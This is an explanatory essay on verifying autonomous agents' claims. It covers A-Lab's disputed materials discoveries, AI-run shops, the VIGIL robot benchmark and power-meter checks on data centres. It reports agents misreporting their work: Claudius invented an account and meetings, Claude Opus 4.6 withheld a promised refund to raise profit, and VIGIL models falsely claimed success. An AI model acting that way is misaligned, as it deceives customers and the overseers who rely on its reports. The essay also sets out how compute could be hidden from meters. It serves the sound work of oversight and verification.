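At A-Lab, in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and put the products in an X-ray machine. Software proposes each recipe, decides whether it worked and chooses what to try next. In November 2023 the team reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024).

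The physical evidence came from X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. A graph of the reflections therefore has peaks in characteristic places, which chemists use to identify the compound. If a powder contains several compounds, their patterns overlap on the graph.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes two programs that read these graphs. The first was a neural network, and the team trained a new copy for each target. The training data were simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared its elements, with 200 variations of each to imitate strain, impurities and other imperfections. The network then classified the real pattern 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched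 off. Its answer was the compound it identified most often, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that answer.

The second program checked that answer by Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern the proposed mixture should produce, then adjusted details such as the crystals' dimensions and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. The attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder by weight. Otherwise, the software looked for a better recipe.

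The system had no measured pattern for any target, so it relied on patterns calculated from predicted crystal structures. The database of predictions represented every crystal as perfectly ordered, with each element in its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 claimed compounds, including two that had needed human help. A-Lab's own analysis classed seven of these as partial successes because the target made up less than half of the product. Of the remaining 36, Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35:

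| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements too poorly to support the claim | 18 |
| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one that fitted better | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

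X-rays can sometimes show whether a compound's atoms are ordered. If the magnesium and nickel atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ had taken separate positions, as predicted, its X-ray pattern should have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing, and the pattern closely matched that of a long-studied mixture in which the two metals share positions.

X-ray measurements could not show whether a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurements with two known compounds, one of them related to the pigment Naples yellow. They argued that nobody should infer a new material when known ones explain the evidence. Their alternatives were not definitive either, because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published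 graphs.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also published further data which, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. The data help to rule out a failed reaction, but they do not answer the most common objection, because an ordered crystal and its disordered version have the same ingredients.

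A formal correction followed in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data, which left 40 claimed successes. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The success rate became 36 out of 57, or 63%. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues assessed.)

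The correction and the critique are easier to reconcile if the original claim is split in two. The claim that A-Lab usually made its target held up fairly well, partly because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version as a success. The claim that the products were new to science did not hold up, and an X-ray pattern alone could not have shown that they were, because establishing novelty also requires a search of what chemists have already made.

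Some doubt remains about the 36. Many of the samples contained prominent by-products. The team that made the claim also reanalysed the same X-ray data, although outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. A different kind of measurement would provide more independent support.

A-Lab has since changed how it reads its results. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for every plausible explanation of an X-ray pattern instead of a single best one. It starts with one known compound, adds others one at a time, and checks by Rietveld refinement whether each addition improves the fit. By default it stops when the improvement falls below 2% or the mixture has five compounds. It then ranks all the mixtures that fit well and groups those that are hard to distinguish with X-rays. Dara can also show whether a mixture of known compounds would explain the pattern as well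 as the new compound a laboratory hopes it has made.

Dara cannot extract information that the X-ray data do not contain, so it leaves ambiguous cases to human experts or other instruments. A-Lab used it this way in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), where human experts evaluated Dara's identifications. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated science, Xu, Wang and colleagues go further and treat a laboratory's results as candidate claims until someone confirms them with a new, independent test. They also warn that a system tuned on a single reward can run more experiments without producing better evidence for its conclusions.

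### Shops with real customers and simulated ones

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as filling the fridge.

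Anthropic's account of the experiment, *Project Vend*, includes several statements by Claudius that were easy to check against real-world facts. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. It also said it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. Later, it promised to deliver goods in person.

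The shop's net worth provided a check on the business as a whole. It fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month, most steeply after Claudius bought metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. The accounts showed that the shop was losing money, but not whether the agent understood this. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly stopped losing money.

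Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending machine over many months. In one early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, and tried to restock the machine with goods that were not there. Counting the stock in the storeroom would have exposed the mistake, but checking the purchase record would not have, because the agent had placed the order.

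A healthy bank balance can also hide a false report. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended its simulated year with an average of about $8,000, then the highest result on the benchmark. In one run, the agent promised a customer a refund but decided to save money by not sending it, which left its balance slightly higher. An overseer who judged the agent by its profit would have rewarded the broken promise, but could have discovered it from the customer's own account.

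The simulator records every transaction, so Andon Labs could find such cases by comparing messages with payments. In a real shop, the overseer could do the same with bank and supplier records. The overseer would need to count the stock separately, since goods can go missing after the agent has paid for them.

### Robots that must say whether they have finished

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that scores what a robot agent achieves separately from what it says it achieved. Its 1,000 tasks take place in simulated homes and include finding an object, opening a refrigerator, moving an object, and looking at a microwave and reporting whether its door is open.

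The agent sees the home only through its own camera, one picture at a time. The simulator does not tell it whether an action worked, because an agent that received such signals could repeat them in its report. To finish a task, the agent must submit a report with a fixed label, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". A program then compares the label with the true state of the simulated home, which the agent cannot see or edit.

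The first score, *W*, is the share of tasks in which the home ends up in the required state. The second, *B*, is the share in which the home is in the required state *and* the agent has reported it correctly. *B* can therefore never be higher than *W*. Together with the reports themselves, the scores separate four outcomes:

- *Missed execution.* The agent does not achieve the goal.
- *Drift after success.* It achieves the goal but carries on until it runs out of steps, without reporting.
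- *Unsupported report.* It reports something that the state of the home contradicts.
- *Verified success.* It achieves the goal and reports it correctly.

An ordinary benchmark would count the first three as the same failure, but only the unsupported report would mislead an overseer. The table gives results for the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, as percentages of all 1,000 tasks.

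| Model | Goal achieved (*W*) | Achieved and correctly reported (*B*) | False report of success | Achieved but never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 35.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning version | 30.7 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 30.2 | 0.4 |
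| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 65.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 4.9 | 20.1 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved almost the same share of goals, but Doubao correctly reported success more than twice as often. InternVL made the fewest false claims of success mainly because it rarely reported anything. It ended only 28% of tasks with a report, and in half of the tasks where it reached the goal, it ran out of steps before reporting success.

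The gap between *W* and *B* does not measure honesty, because it counts only goals that the agent achieved. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, falsely reported success in 65% of all tasks, but its gap was only about 4 percentage points because it achieved few goals. *B* does not reward honesty either, since an agent that fails gets the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success.

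We can estimate from the published figures how often an agent's report of success is false, if we leave out the tasks that only ask about an object's state. In the other tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported success correctly 451 times and falsely 225 times, so about a third of its claims were false. Claude Sonnet 4 reported success correctly 154 times and falsely 650 times, so about four in five of its claims were false. Both rates are much worse than the roughly 12% for software agents serving airline and retail customers, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

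Depending on the model, 65 to 88% of the false claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant. The agents may have misjudged what they saw, or they may have used "success" as a routine way to end the task. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents reported badly because they kept getting stuck. They added signals for a blocked path and for an object out of reach. With these signals, Gemini achieved its goals 13.9 percentage points more often and correctly reported almost all of the additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of verified success rose by less than one point. It often made no report where it had previously made a false one.

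Later models have improved on some of these scores. *Capek 0.5* (2026) describes a robotics model that beat a version of Qwen3.6 on both *W* and *B*. *EmbodiExp* (2026) also uses VIGIL but gives only *W*, so its results cannot show whether agents that do more of the work also report it more accurately.

VIGIL's check is exact only because the simulator records where everything is. A real kitchen has no such record, and Chen and colleagues have not tested physical robots. Someone overseeing a robot in a real kitchen would need substitutes, such as a contact sensor on the refrigerator door or a measurement of the electricity used by the lamp that the robot says it switched on. Each would need calibration and protection. VIGIL can still show, before anyone buys those sensors, which models' reports most need checking.

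### Power meters outside a data centre

Governments that agree to limit the training of powerful AI models will want to check what each other's data centres are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to do this, from security features inside the chips to protection for whistleblowers. One is to place sensors such as power meters beside the chips. Inspectors would first check that the computing an operator declares took place, for example by repeating some of it. They would then compare the declared total with the amount the power readings imply.

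Chips can report their own power use, but the operator's software passes the figures on and could falsify them or replay old ones. An inspector's meter avoids that software, but calibration is still a problem because the energy a chip needs for one operation depends on what it is doing.

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of computing, and work of this kind uses between 1 and 1.3 joules a unit. The inspector has to accept any reading up to 130 joules. If the declared work used only 100 joules, the other 30 could have powered 30 undeclared units at 1 joule each. The declaration could therefore omit almost a quarter of the computing even if the energy reading was accurate.

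Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turn this reasoning into a general limit. The energy reading cannot exclude hidden computing up to

(*C* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + *U*) ÷ *r*₃.

*C* is the number of operations declared, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy each could honestly need. *U* is the uncertainty in the energy used for other things, such as cooling, and *r*₃ is the least energy a hidden operation could need. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit. The smaller limit, divided by the most computing of the declared kind that the machine could have done in the period, is *β*.

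From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated three figures:

| Situation | Hidden computing, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Most that the power reading alone cannot exclude | 1.16 |
| Least that a test schedule hid while using the energy of honest work | 0.41 |
| Most that the inspector cannot exclude under the tightest restrictions | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because chips carry out some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. It is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most helpful to a cheat, which may be impossible in any real schedule. But the test shows that the problem can arise in practice. The true limit for a power reading alone is between 0.41 and 1.16.

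A former US rule required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a data centre could perform 10²⁷ operations during an inspection period, and the A100 figures apply to all its chips. In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out 1.16 × 10²⁷ hidden operations, over 11 times the reporting threshold. Under the tightest restrictions, that figure would fall to 5.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. To achieve this, the inspector would need much more than a meter, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the conditions observed on site.

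All three figures assume that the meter is perfect, that nobody can tamper with it, and that the declared work really ran. If the work did not run, the operator could use the energy declared for it on something else, which is why Baker and colleagues combine the meter with other checks.

Power measurements can also help identify the kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings. In each recording, the chip was training one of 17 language models, using one to produce answers, or doing one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Training repeatedly updates the model, and each update leaves a recognisable pattern in the current.

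Their classifier sorted the recordings into these three groups with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955 out of 1. This score gives each group equal weight and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognised training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% of the time for the remaining one, depending on the language model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the figure may not hold for a new disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, and at the upper end a training run would take more than three times as long.

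Even with 97% accuracy on five-second recordings, the classifier could raise many false alarms. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so if the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of them as training, an honest operator would set off about 520 false alarms per chip every day. Inspectors would have to look for repeated flags, and they would need to know how often false alarms occur together.

The two methods also need different instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe detects rapid changes in current but not its steady level, so it cannot measure the total energy that Kimpson and colleagues' calculation requires. Both studies measured individual chips, and a data centre may contain many thousands drawing power at once. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get round such sensors until research has advanced substantially.

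### How the four settings compare

| Setting | Who controls the instrument | How well it is calibrated | How soon the truth appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | The laboratory that makes the claim | Well for many known crystals, poorly where order and disorder look alike | Objections within weeks, a correction after more than two years |
| Shops | Banks, customers and suppliers for payments, whoever counts the goods for stock | Payments need almost no calibration | Hours to weeks |
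| Robots in VIGIL | The benchmark's simulator | Exactly, because the simulator defines the truth | As soon as the task ends |
| Data centres | The inspector, on the operator's premises | Only on individual chips, with wide margins | Readings within seconds, but hidden work may never come to light |

Control of the instrument mattered less at A-Lab than in the earlier cases of tampering. The laboratory ran its own X-ray machine, but nobody accused it of falsifying the measurements. It published the X-ray patterns, so chemists elsewhere could dispute its interpretation of them. An overseer who can't own the instrument should therefore at least demand the raw readings as well as the agent's interpretation.

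In a data centre, an inspector with an excellent meter may still learn little, because the same reading fits too many amounts of computing. Repeating some of the declared work, unlike fitting better seals, would narrow that range, just as supervised weeks narrow the range of outputs that fit a workshop's electricity bill.

Fast checking matters most when an agent acts on its own conclusions. A-Lab's software used each reading to choose the next recipe, so a misread pattern could send later experiments in the wrong direction long before any outsider saw it. Shops have the same problem on a smaller scale, because an agent that wrongly records a delivery as received will promise the goods to customers. In both cases, the overseer can require a second check before the agent proceeds, but only for results that many later decisions depend on.
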